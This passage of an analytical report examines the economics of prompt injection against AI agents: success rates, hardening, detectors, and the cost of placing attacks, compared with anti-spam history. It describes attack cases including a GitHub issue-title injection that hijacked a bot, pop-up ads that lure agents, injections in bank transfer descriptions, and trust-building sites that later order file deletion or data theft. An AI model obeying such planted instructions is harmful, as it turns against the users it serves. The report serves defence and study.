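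Lack of skill is part of the explanation among people who do want money. Since January 2026, researchers at the security company Sophos have seen more criminals advertising for specialists to help them use AI, including prompt engineers. But Google found hardly anyone using the data-theft injections that researchers had already published, even though copying an attack takes much less skill than inventing one.

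Some attackers also have plenty of skill. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) describes an attacker who put an injection in the title of a GitHub issue. An AI bot that sorted issues obeyed it, and the attacker obtained the credential needed to publish new versions of Cline, a coding tool. For eight hours, everyone who installed or updated Cline also received OpenClaw, an AI agent with full access to the computer. Cline was downloaded about 4,000 times in that period. Installing OpenClaw doesn't earn anything by itself, so the attacker did the difficult technical part without making money from it.

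Proofpoint suspects that criminals have little incentive to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. So besides satisfying the profit equation, an injection attack must earn more than whatever else the attacker could do with the same time. An attacker who could make $8,000 from ordinary phishing would not choose the mass attack that made $5,000 if both took the same effort.

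Low profit therefore seems a better explanation than low skill for why so few people try to make money through injection attacks, although the evidence is thin. If so, whether these attempts stay rare depends on conditions that model developers don't control, such as how many users give their agents a payment card and how well older scams work.

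## How much model hardening lowers the success rate

Model developers control how often an exposed agent follows the attacker's instructions (p in the profit equation), which is one condition for a profitable attack. They lower p by training the model on attacks, teaching it whose instructions take priority, and screening what it reads. Most large developers combine these methods.

### Training and screening

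In adversarial training, a developer collects injections from hired testers or from an attacking model like the one OpenAI built for Atlas. The developer then trains the agent's model until it continues with the user's task despite them. This costs money before release but adds no delay when the agent runs. However, the model may also start to resist instructions it should follow. To order a filter, Dana's agent has to follow instructions on the shop's page, such as choosing a refrigerator model, and some shops charge a legitimate fee.

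Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, with the developer's rules first, the user's requests second, and anything on a web page last. This training also adds no delay. OpenAI researchers proposed this "instruction hierarchy" in 2024 and found that it sometimes made their model refuse harmless requests.

Ranking works best when an instruction openly conflicts with one of higher rank. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections, which a user types into the conversation, but only 97.13% of indirect ones. That is about one failure in 10,000 direct attacks and one in 35 indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described a similar gap for an earlier model. The gap probably exists partly because a good indirect injection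 doesn't contradict the user's instructions. The $4 fee on Dana's page looks like a step in her task, so the model has no obvious conflict to resolve.

The ranking can also go wrong when users paste in malicious text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5, or better, on every injection test. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that it got worse at resisting malicious text pasted in by users. The model may give this text the user's rank because it arrives as part of the user's message.

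Detectors are separate programs, often small AI models, that look for injections before the main model acts on a page. They add time and expense to every page. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens read, so reading a 10,000-token page costs 8 cents. A detector of the same size would double that, which is a good reason to use a smaller one.

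False alarms may be the bigger problem. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight pages per million. A detector that caught all eight but also flagged one ordinary page in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every eight injections it caught. If the agent stops at each alarm, it leaves legitimate tasks unfinished, and if it asks the user each time, she will soon learn to click "continue" without reading.

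### Current rates for browser agents

Anthropic published detailed browser results for Claude Fable 5.1, the version before Fable 5.2, in its 2026 system card. The company built 110 web environments that the model had not seen in training, each with an injection that the agent was certain to encounter. Professional testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Each environment allowed ten attempts, or 1,100 per model.

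| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no injection safeguards | Environments with a success | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |

Auto mode combines a detector for incoming text with a second program that blocks dangerous actions. The second program is close to a limit enforced outside the model, so hardening doesn't account for all of the results in the last column. The column without safeguards doesn't reflect actual use of the tested product, Claude Cowork, which always runs the detector.

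Zero successes in 1,100 attempts is a very good result, but if the attempts were independent, a true rate as high as 0.27% would produce it about one time in twenty. The uncertainty is larger than that because each environment accounted for ten attempts, so they weren't fully independent. The testers had also designed the attacks for a different model and without auto mode as an obstacle.

Of the 29 successful attacks counted against Fable 5.1, 21 were actually against older models. Anthropic runs classifiers that look for hacking and dangerous biology, and when one flags an attempt, an older model answers instead. This happened in about 16% of attempts. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time against the older models and less than 1% of the time against Fable 5.1 itself. The two groups of attempts may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a safeguard against one kind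 of misuse can make an agent easier to hijack.

The security company PromptArmor tests newer models from several developers with *FrontierBreach*. The test gives agents long office tasks rather than browsing tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio, and plants attacks based on ones the company's researchers have seen. The attacks' goals include data theft and ransomware. PromptArmor sells AI security and set out to build attacks that still work on the best models, so its attack success rates should be high. The published figures are based on up to five attempts per test.

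| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 7.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 22.4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.4% |
| xAI | Grok 4.5, 91.4% | Grok 4.7, 33.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, 10.0% | Claude Fable 5.2, 10.0% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 50.0% |

OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust" to injections than GPT-5.6 Sol, and PromptArmor's figures support that, with the injection success rate falling by more than three quarters. Comparisons between model versions aren't controlled experiments, because the models also differ in size and ability, but falls this large show that p can drop quickly. It can also rise, as it apparently did at Moonshot.

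The tests disagree about which developer is ahead. Gray Swan, which runs contests in attacking AI systems, worked with British and American government institutes and model developers to build a benchmark that replays 1,804 attacks from those contests. Attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and 24–53% for most others. In PromptArmor's test, Fable 5.2 did worse than both Gemini 4 models. The two tests used different models and attacks. PromptArmor's results are also uncertain by about four percentage points either way, too much to reliably separate Fable 5.2 from GPT-6 Astra.

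### An agent that is diverted but fails to finish

An injection can divert an agent from its task without achieving the attacker's goal. Evtimov and colleagues measured the two outcomes separately in *WASP* (2025), a test on copies of a discussion forum and a code-hosting site. The attacker could only do what an ordinary user could, such as post a comment. Depending on the model and setup, agents started to follow the planted instructions in 16–86% of cases but completed the attacker's goal in only 0–17%.

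The researchers called this "security by incompetence". The agents of 2025 often failed halfway through a complicated theft, just as they did with their users' own tasks. This protection disappears as agents improve. Suppose a weak agent is diverted 80% of the time and finishes the attacker's task in 15% of those cases, so p is 12%. If a later model is diverted only 20% of the time but finishes the task in 90% of those cases, p rises to 18%, even though diversions fell by three quarters.

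The attacker earns money only if the agent completes the attack. Anthropic's browser test uses a program to check whether the injection achieved its aim, so its rates are closer to p than a count of diversions would be. How much an agent's incompetence protects users also depends on how many steps the attack takes. Paying a $3 license fee takes a few steps, while finding a company's confidential files and sending them out may take dozens.

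### What repeated tries cost the attacker

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. At Fable 5.1's attack success rate of 2.64% without safeguards, that is about 38 attempts.

All 29 successes occurred in ten of the 110 environments, where the attacks succeeded in 29 of 100 attempts. In the other hundred environments, all 1,000 attempts failed. An attacker could therefore repeat a bad injection many times without success, but would need only a few attempts with a good one.

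Older results show the same pattern over more attempts. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 model, succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent, about eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. Some cases evidently took very few attempts, while in about a fifth of those without safeguards, all 200 failed.

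Where successes are very rare, extra attempts raise the attacker's overall chance of success by closer to what independence predicts. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance of a success against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. Against Claude Opus 5, it was 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. Fifteen independent attempts at 0.4% would give 5.8%, so extra attempts against Opus 5 helped the attacker almost as much as independent ones would have.

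These numbers let us estimate how much hardening adds to an attacker's costs. Suppose the attacker practices on his own account and each attempt makes the agent read 50,000 tokens and write 2,500. At Fable 5.2's prices, each attempt costs about 50 cents, so 38 attempts cost $19. At a success rate of one in a thousand, a success costs $500. Even auto mode's result of 0 successes in 1,100 attempts is compatible with one success per 370 attempts, which would cost $185 per success.

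The computing bill is therefore small next to the $5,000 in setup costs assumed earlier for the mass attack. Hardening makes the attack harder in other ways. The attacker needs the skill to write an injection that can work at all, and for most environments in Anthropic's test nobody had a working injection. He also has to practice without being noticed by the company that runs the model, which can watch for strange requests and close his account.

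### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks mostly measures how well a model resists attacks its developer may already know about, but a real attacker can study the defense first. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defenses against injections and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). Most of these defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

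Those defenses were mainly academic proposals, and commercial models have improved since. But Anthropic's 2026 results show that a better attacker can still raise the success rate sharply. Anthropic reported results for two versions of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from its failures. Both versions faced the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks.

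| Model | Older attacker | Newer attacker | Newer attacker, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5's failure rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93% between the first two columns, although the model itself was unchanged. An attack success rate therefore depends on both the model and the attacker, and a figure such as 3% is incomplete without the attacker's skill and the number of attempts.

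The detector blocked more than three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Fable 5.1. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, down from 38 without the detector. A defense that stops most attempts does much more damage to an attacker's business that gets one chance per victim than to an attacker who can try 200 times.

Anthropic considers this test far harsher than reality, and there are good reasons to agree. Shade had trained on the very scenarios it was tested on, whereas real attackers usually don't know exactly how the victim has set up the agent, and repeated attempts may expose them. The older models that step in after an alarm also distort the figures for Fable 5.1, since every successful attack came through them and none through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Finally, the test used coding tasks. When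 the older Shade attacked agents that operate a computer through its screen, which is closer to web browsing, it succeeded in only two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, and the detector made no difference.

*MUZZLE* (2026) describes an automated system that watches how a web agent behaves and revises its attacks after each failure. It found 37 new attacks across four web applications, covering ten harmful goals. Two of the attacks crossed from one application to another. This shows that finding new attacks no longer takes much human labor, but the count doesn't measure how often any of them would work on the open web.

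Benchmark results go out of date for the same reason. The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases on Gray Swan's benchmark, and that none succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In the later system card for Fable 5.1, Opus 5's figure on Gray Swan's benchmark was 4.8%, and a new set of browser attacks succeeded 2.09% of the time with the safeguards off. Gray Swan had added 670 attacks in the meantime, and the later test also included the older substitute models, so the increase isn't all due to better attacks. Still, a developer has to keep hardening a model to keep the measured attack success rate from rising.

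### One injection against every copy

Many agents run on the same model, so an injection that works on one agent will probably work on others. Some injections also work across models. Gray Swan chose its 1,804 attacks because they had worked on several models, and the attacks that Anthropic's testers developed on Opus 4.7 still sometimes work on newer models.

This makes the published rates misleading estimates of p, because they average over all injections, while an attacker can test his first and plant only one that works. A rate of 2.64% could mean that every injection fools 2.64% of agents, or that a few fool many agents and the rest fool none. Anthropic's browser results are much closer to the second case. If the attacker's injection performed like the attacks in the ten vulnerable environments, p would be about 29%, eleven times the published average. It would probably be lower on the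 open web, where users give their agents different tasks and run different software.

Depending on one model is also a disadvantage for the attacker, because a single update can stop the injection from working on all of a product's users. He then has to spend time and money finding another injection that works, and his income depends on how long each one lasts.

Suppose an attacker has spent $5,000 on setup and reaches 1,000 agents a day with an injection that fools 29% of them. As in the earlier mass attack, each hijacked agent brings him $1.50 on average, and each exposure costs half a cent. He makes $430 a day and needs 12 days to recover his setup costs. If the developer fixes the flaw after a week, he loses about $2,000. If the fix takes a month, he makes $7,900. A developer who can't reduce the success rate any further can still make the attack unprofitable by fixing the flaw sooner.

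A fast reaction requires someone to notice the attack. People will complain about a page that takes $50 from a hundred people a week, but they may not notice an injection that subtly steers purchases. Updates also don't reach everybody. Some companies run their own copies of openly available models and may not replace them for months. Older models can also remain in use inside newer products, as the substitutes behind Fable 5.1 did.

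### When a small remaining rate still pays

Model hardening works regardless of the attacker's motive, and a developer can deploy it without anyone else's cooperation. This makes it one of the few defenses against the many injections on live websites that wouldn't make anyone money.

Hardening alone can also make an attack unprofitable. The mass attack described earlier breaks even when 0.67% of agents obey the injection. Fable 5.1's average rate without safeguards is about four times that, so the attacker would profit. With auto mode, even a true rate of 0.27% would leave him well below break-even, unless he can find an injection much better than the ones Anthropic's testers used.

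The success rate that remains after hardening matters more when the attacker pays nothing per exposure. Under the earlier assumptions, the seller of the fake $3 license needs 196 payments to break even. If 5% of the agents that obey can pay, that takes about 65,000 visits at Fable 5's success rate of 6.04%, about 150,000 at Fable 5.1's 2.64%, and almost 1.5 million at 0.27%. His page is unlikely to get that many visits, so hardening would probably stop him. But someone who could place the same text on a site with tens of millions of visits would still make money.

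A low success rate gives even less protection when one success is worth a lot of money. In the targeted attack on a company's payment agent, the assumed success rate was 0.1% per attempt, the same as Fable 5.1's first-attempt rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. With 500 independent attempts, the attacker still expected to make $176,000.

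## Raising the cost of placing an attack in front of agents

An attacker earns nothing from an injection until agents read it, and getting it read costs money. This expense makes up most of c, the cost per exposure in the profit equation, and part of the fixed cost F. Email and web companies spent years trying to raise these costs for spammers, and researchers recorded how the spammers responded.

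### What a place on the web costs

An attacker can build a site and push it up the search results, buy an advertisement, post a review, or send a message that the agent will read. Published prices come from different years. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) gives prices for Chinese (.cn) web addresses. *The Cost of Beating Automated Turing Tests*, an old list from the email security company Cloudmark, gives prices for accounts.

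| Channel | What the attacker has to obtain | Known price |
|---|---|---|
| His own site | a domain, hosting and a search ranking | .cn domain: about $0.15, later about $10 |
| Review or comment | an account on the site | Yahoo email account: $0.01; Facebook account: $0.10 |
| Email | a way to deliver bulk mail | under $0.0001 per message in 2008 |
| Bank transfer | a bank account and the victim's account number | €0.02 sent in a 2026 test; $13 for the account |

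What matters to the attacker is the price per agent that reads his text:

cost per exposure = price of the place / (agents per day × days until removal)

The mass attacker described earlier earns 1.5 cents per exposure, or $1.50 a day if 100 agents read his text daily. At that rate, he recovers the price of a $10 domain in about a week and the price of a 10-cent account in under two hours. If defenders remove the text after three days, he earns $4.50, which is less than he paid for the domain but 45 times what he paid for the account. Defenders can therefore reduce his profit by raising the price or by removing the text sooner. If they only raise the price, the account would have to cost more than $4.50 for him to lose money.

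### Advertisements and two-cent transfers

An advertisement lets an attacker put text on a popular site without an account there. *AdInject* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) tested pop-up ads presented as blocking content the agent needed. Each had a button labeled "Close AD" that led to another page. In one setup, agents running GPT-4o clicked the ad in 93.5% of tasks and agents running Claude 3.7 in 66.7%. Neither model ever clicked an ordinary coffee ad or one containing an order to disregard all prior instructions. Telling the GPT-4o agent to avoid ads hardly helped. A warning about the "Close AD" button, placed next to the user's task, reduced its click rate to 57%.

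These models are old, and Wang and colleagues used a mock ad server, so no advertising company had a chance to reject the ads. They also counted clicks, and after a click the attacker's page would still have to get the agent to do something harmful. But if the attacker pays only for clicks, he pays nothing for agents that ignore the ad. Assuming he pays 50 cents per click and earns $1.50 from each agent that then obeys the page, he breaks even if a third of the agents that click obey.

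Placing an attack through a bank transfer can be cheaper. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes how the security company Blue41 tested the AI assistant in the app of Bunq, a digital bank. The testers sent a customer €0.02 with an injection in the transaction description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and displayed a phishing message that looked like the bank's own request to log in again. Bunq's existing filters caught a crude injection but missed one that resembled ordinary transaction data. Bunq has since fixed the flaw.

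This attack targeted a banking assistant, not a web agent, and the customer still had to fall for the message. Sending the transfer to a million customers would cost €20,000, and the attacker would need their account numbers. A higher minimum transfer would make the attack more expensive, but it would also affect everyone who sends small amounts. Not giving the assistant descriptions it doesn't need would be simpler, and is one of the remedies Blue41 discussed with the bank.

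### A price that honest senders can't afford

Instead of charging senders money for email, proof of work makes their computers solve a puzzle for each message. The puzzle takes time to solve but almost none to check. In 2004, Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to stop spam.

A spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to buy, power and connect. To make a profit of $100 a day with 100 computers, he needed each one to bring in $2 a day. At 0.005 cents per message, a price at which spamming was barely profitable, each computer had to send 40,000 messages a day. A puzzle that took 2.2 seconds per message would keep it from sending more.

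But if the puzzles made spam scarce, spammers could charge more for it. Advertisers had once paid 0.1 cents per message. At about three sales per 100,000 messages, that is $33 per sale, which some advertisers could still afford, since a mortgage lead was worth $50. At that price the spammer needs to send only 2,000 messages a day, so the puzzle has to take 43 seconds.

The average honest computer sent about 60 messages a day, not counting mailing lists. Spammers would buy machines that solved puzzles up to four times as fast as other people's, so puzzles that limited those machines to 2,000 messages a day would limit a slow honest machine to only about eight times the average. Spammers could also steal computing time. If they controlled a million infected computers, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email would require 346-second puzzles, which would limit each computer to 250 messages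 a day, only about four times the honest average.

Laurie and Clayton compared these limits with one day's records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Between 0.6% and 1.6% of the customers sent more than the limits allowed. Hourly limits would have affected 5–13%, because many people turn on their computers just before they write. Adam Back, the inventor of a well-known proof-of-work system, objected that only first contacts between strangers need proof of work. Laurie (2004) accepted in his reply, *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, that this might change the numbers, but he thought it would add a lot of complications.

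A similar charge for publishing web pages could be even less fair, because an honest shop may have thousands of pages while an attacker may need only one.

### How spammers got around higher prices

CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites ask visitors to type, were supposed to keep out software, so spammers hired people to solve them. For the 2010 study *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues sent images to eight solving services for up to four months and also signed up as workers. The services charged $1–20 per thousand CAPTCHAs and typically answered in 14 seconds, and all but one got 86–89% of answers right. Competition pushed wages down from about $10 per thousand in 2007 to as little as $0.50 in 2010.

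Changing the puzzle gave defenders only a short advantage over these workers. In December 2009 Microsoft began using a CAPTCHA in which people picked out the cats from pictures of cats and dogs. Within about five weeks, one service offered to solve these puzzles for $4 per thousand, twice its usual price, and got 46.5% of them right.

Motoyama and colleagues still see a use for CAPTCHAs. A solution cost a tenth of a cent and one spam message earned about a thousandth of a cent, so a spammer had to send 100 messages from a new email account to recover the cost of the CAPTCHA. If the email company closed the account sooner, the spammer lost money. The CAPTCHA gave the company time to notice abuse, but each fall in the price of a solution shortened that time.

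Checking phone numbers raised the price much more. The same study reports that Gmail accounts went from $8 per thousand to being hard to find at any price after Google began texting codes to some new users. By October 2012 one seller was offering phone-verified accounts for $100 per thousand, according to Kammerer's mailing-list post *registration for youtube, gmail over Tor* (2012). These are anecdotes, but they suggest that supply recovered within about two years at roughly twelve times the old price.

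Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues (2014), in *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts*, studied this market for ten months. They bought 4,695 Google accounts and examined a random sample of 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse. Sellers were getting free numbers from internet phone services. They also used short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia, probably with help from people who verified accounts in bulk. Account prices fell by 30–40% during the study, until Google penalized the phone carriers that sellers abused most. Defenders could therefore keep the price up only by continuing to find and close the cheapest source of numbers.

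Domain registration is a closer comparison for an attacker with his own site. Until 2009 a .cn domain cost one yuan, and spammers bought them in large numbers. That December the Chinese registry began to require paper documents, and the lowest price rose to 69 yuan, or about $10. Liu and colleagues used spam messages, a blacklist and registration records to track how spammers responded. Spammers stopped registering .cn domains almost immediately. For six weeks they kept using the ones they already owned, then they switched to Russian .ru domains within a week, and the total amount of spam didn't change.

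The new rules also coincided with a large drop in other registrations. The number of .cn domains fell from 13.7 million to just over 6 million in a year, according to CADNA, an industry coalition against domain name abuse. Some of the lost domains had belonged to people exploiting other companies' names, so it is unclear how many honest owners gave up theirs.

Taking domains away from spammers hurt them more than raising the price of domains. In September 2010 eNom, one of the largest registrars (companies that sell domains), agreed to act on reports about illegal online pharmacies. Of the 1,223 eNom pharmacy domains that Liu and colleagues had found in spam, eNom froze 825, which stopped their owners from moving them to other registrars. The owners of another 151 moved theirs in time. But eNom had sold only 9% of the pharmacy domains in the study, and most of the freezes came on a single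 day in late December, whereas an earlier study had found that spammers used a domain for less than six days on average. Spammers could also choose among roughly a thousand registrars, far more than the number of banks available to them.

### Making planted text expensive for agents

Developers could apply this to web agents by letting them read only sites with an established record. If agents ignored domains less than three months old, an attacker could still buy domains in advance, as spammers did with .cn domains, but would need another domain at least three months old each time defenders removed one. The rule would also exclude honest new shops, and it wouldn't stop an attacker from posting a review or an ad on an old site.

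Attackers can also buy accounts that already have a record. Hearn (2012), a Google engineer in the same discussion as Kammerer, wrote that Google examined young accounts more closely, so sellers charged more for "aged" ones, though he doubted that the aged accounts worked. DarkOwl's *Darknet Economy of Social Media Accounts* describes sellers who set prices by an account's age, posts and followers.

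A shop could instead ask reviewers for a deposit and keep it if a review contains an injection. Honest reviewers would get their money back, which avoids part of the problem with proof of work. If 1,000 agents read a planted review before the shop removes it, the mass attacker earns $15, so the deposit would have to be larger than that. Few people would put down $15 to review a water filter. If the shop removed the review after 100 agents had read it, a deposit of $1.50 would be enough. Even then, an attacker who stole an honest customer's account would risk the customer's deposit.

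Shops and forums can also check text before any agent sees it. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, checking a 500-token review once costs 0.4 cents, while having 1,000 agents each check it would cost a total of $4. Checking in advance works less well for an attacker's own site, because the attacker can change the page afterward or show the checker different text. Search engines and registrars would then have to remove the site before the attacker recovered its cost.

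### Earning an agent's trust first

A site's track record protects agents only if attackers can't afford to build one. In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) built sites that first gave coding agents correct, useful help and then gave them harmful instructions, such as to delete files or send data to an outsider. They tested 56 simulated office tasks and counted an attack as successful if it worked in either of two attempts.

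| Agent and model | Success with no earlier help | Success after five correct pieces of help |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 85.7% |
| ZCode, GLM-5.3-Flash | 37.5% | 67.9% |

The agents received all the help within one session, so the site needed no history. The attacker can write the help once and reuse it for every visitor. Xu and colleagues give no costs, but a model could write half a dozen pages for less than a dollar at current prices, and a domain costs around $10. The attack succeeded 3.4 times as often against the Codex agent, so an attacker could pay 3.4 times as much per exposure and still break even.

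The hard part for attackers is knowing what to write. They have to know the steps of the task, what the agent will search for and which authority it will believe. For common software, they can find most of this in public manuals. For a company's internal process, they would have to study the company, which is worthwhile only if its agent is worth a lot to them.

The attacker also needs agents to find the site. The team put harmless versions of the help pages on the public web, each on its own domain, and let the ZCode agent search with Bing. The agent found the right site in 46 of 56 tasks and followed the help in 43. In the ten tasks where it didn't find the site, pages with similar titles ranked higher. The success rate is surprisingly high for new sites, although the searches were for specialized topics with little competition.

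Telling agents to act only on identifiers listed in a trusted registry reduced the attack success rate to 17.9% for Codex and 12.5% for ZCode. However, a registered company can still ask for something it has no right to. In the same tests, no attack succeeded when agents were told that a web page could never authorize a sensitive action, and the agents still completed every task, but the attackers hadn't adapted to that rule.

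### What AI does to these prices

AI reduces the cost of any work that is mostly writing. On Cloudmark's list, a thousand plain Facebook accounts cost $100, while a thousand with filled-in profiles cost $850. The extra 75 cents per account presumably paid for someone to make the account look real, which a language model can now do for very little. Models can also write a different text for each site, so defenders can't find a whole campaign by searching for one repeated phrase.

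The savings are less obvious for CAPTCHAs. If each image takes up 1,000 tokens, reading a thousand of them with Fable 5.2 would cost about $8, while human solvers charged as little as $1 per thousand in 2010. An attacker would need a much cheaper model to save money.

AI does little to reduce the price of a domain, a phone number or a bank account, and it can't make a new domain three months old. Defenders who want to raise attackers' costs should therefore rely more on requiring a phone number, a bank account or an older domain than on checking the quality of a site's text or the number of posts on an account.

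## What blocking payments did to spam and attack-for-hire sellers

An account that can take card payments is harder to replace than a domain or a phone number. Between 2011 and 2014, brand owners, card networks and PayPal got many such accounts closed. Some belonged to people who sold counterfeit goods through spam, and others to websites that attack a chosen target for a fee. Researchers recorded what the sellers did next. The researchers' findings are the best evidence of how payment intervention (closing, freezing or refusing the accounts an abusive business uses to collect money) could affect people who profit from hijacked agents.

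### How a card payment works

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes at least five parties to a Visa or Mastercard payment: the cardholder, the issuing bank that provided the card, the card network, the merchant, and the merchant's bank, called the acquiring bank. When Dana's agent enters her card number to pay the $4 fee, the attacker's site passes the number and the amount to his acquiring bank, which sends a request through the card network to Dana's bank. Before authorizing the payment, her bank can check her balance, the acquiring bank's identity and country, and a four-digit code for the merchant's line of business. If it authorizes the payment, it sets the $4 aside. The money moves to the acquiring bank at settlement, often about a day later.

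The acquiring bank takes a risk on every merchant it accepts. Dana can dispute the charge months later, which forces a refund called a chargeback, and if the merchant has disappeared by then, the acquiring bank has to pay. Banks therefore classify some trades, including online pharmacies and pornography, as high-risk, and many banks refuse them altogether. Those that accept them may take 10% or more of each sale, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop. They also commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. If a pharmacy sold $1 million a month under a 180-day holdback, the bank would hold about $600,000 of its money at any time, and the pharmacy could lose all of it after a complaint of criminal activity.

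Small sellers usually can't get a merchant account directly from a bank, but they can sign up with a payment service provider such as PayPal or Stripe, which has its own contract with an acquiring bank. These accounts are easier to open, but the provider can close them without asking anyone else.

### Three banks behind most of the spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam from the message to the bank. They gathered 969 million links from three months of spam and visited sites on the domains used in 98% of them. About 365 million of the links led to 45 businesses selling drugs, imitation luxury goods or pirated software. Most of these businesses were affiliate programs, which run the shops, take the payments and ship the goods, while independent spammers bring in customers for a commission.

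The team then attempted 120 purchases. The banks authorized 76 of the payments, and the team identified 13 acquiring banks from the card records. One order began with a Viagra advertisement sent by a network of infected computers. The domain came from a Russian registrar, and the shop was hosted in Brazil and the payment page in Turkey. The money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

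To compare ways of disrupting this trade, Levchenko and colleagues considered how much effort each one takes and how much it costs the seller:

cost to the seller = replacement cost + revenue lost before the replacement works

Suppose a program takes in $10,000 a day. If a registrar suspends its domain, the program can buy another for a dollar and loses about $70 in sales during the ten-minute switch. If it loses its bank and needs two weeks to find another, it loses $140,000 in sales, plus the setup fees and perhaps the holdback.

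The team had no exact figures for these costs, but the differences were large enough to compare the options.

| Resource | Largest supplier's share of the spam trade | Alternatives | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar | almost 40% | about 900 registrars | under $1 per domain in bulk |
| Web hosting | just over 10% | thousands of companies, millions of infected computers | from $30 a month |
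| Acquiring bank | over 60% | few banks willing to take high-risk sellers | days or weeks, plus fees and holdback |

Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods. Registrars were also fairly concentrated, but a seller who lost one could cheaply move to another, as spammers did when .cn domains became expensive. The team found no middleman who would provide even a shared bank account in less than five days.

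The 95% figure is an estimate from 76 purchases, all made with Visa cards. It assumes that every site in a program used the same bank as the sites where the team bought something. Later orders suggested that programs had few banks to choose from. Many programs changed banks over the next four months, but only one of the banks they used was new to the team.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American issuing banks refuse certain online payments to blacklisted acquiring banks. A few test purchases could keep the blacklist up to date faster than sellers could find new banks. The researchers expected pressure on the acquiring banks to be too slow, but brand owners and card networks tried that approach.

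### What happened after complaints

A complaint starts with a test purchase, because only a payment record shows the merchant account. The brand owner sends the evidence to Visa, which identifies the acquiring bank and warns it. According to Krebs on Security (2012), the bank can contest the complaint; otherwise it must prevent further sales or face escalating fines. The manager of one pharmacy program wrote on a Russian forum that from November 2011 the fines were $25,000 for every domain offering Viagra or certain other brand-name drugs. Banks could usually recover these fines from the merchants.

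McCoy and colleagues spent two years buying from 40 drug and software programs, and 429 of their 676 attempted orders succeeded. They obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant account stopped appearing in their purchases within 30 days of the complaint. A test purchase cost a few tens of dollars, while a seller who had to leave a bank could lose more than $1 million in holdback.

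Losing one account doesn't necessarily put a seller out of business, so the team looked at the next purchase from a program after each account stopped being used, whether or not anyone had complained about that account.

| Next purchase | Pharmacy, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacy, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
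| Succeeded through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

For software, complaints seem to have doubled the chance that a program stopped taking payments, but the 38% figure comes from only six of 16 accounts. If complaints had no effect, luck would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine. Pharmacy programs were slightly less likely to stop after a complaint than without one, and that gap could also be luck.

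The clearest effect of complaints was to drive sellers to other banks. After a complaint, only about 10% of programs' next purchases went through the same bank, compared with 36% when there was no complaint. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Each move could cost a seller sales and holdback.

The complaints weren't assigned at random, so other differences between the accounts may have influenced the results. Brand owners may have pursued the largest pharmacy programs first, and those would be the best prepared. The table partly supports this. After a complaint, 28% of the next pharmacy purchases went through an account the team had already seen in use at another bank, compared with 11% without a complaint. One program, 33Drugs, had accounts at four banks within a few months.

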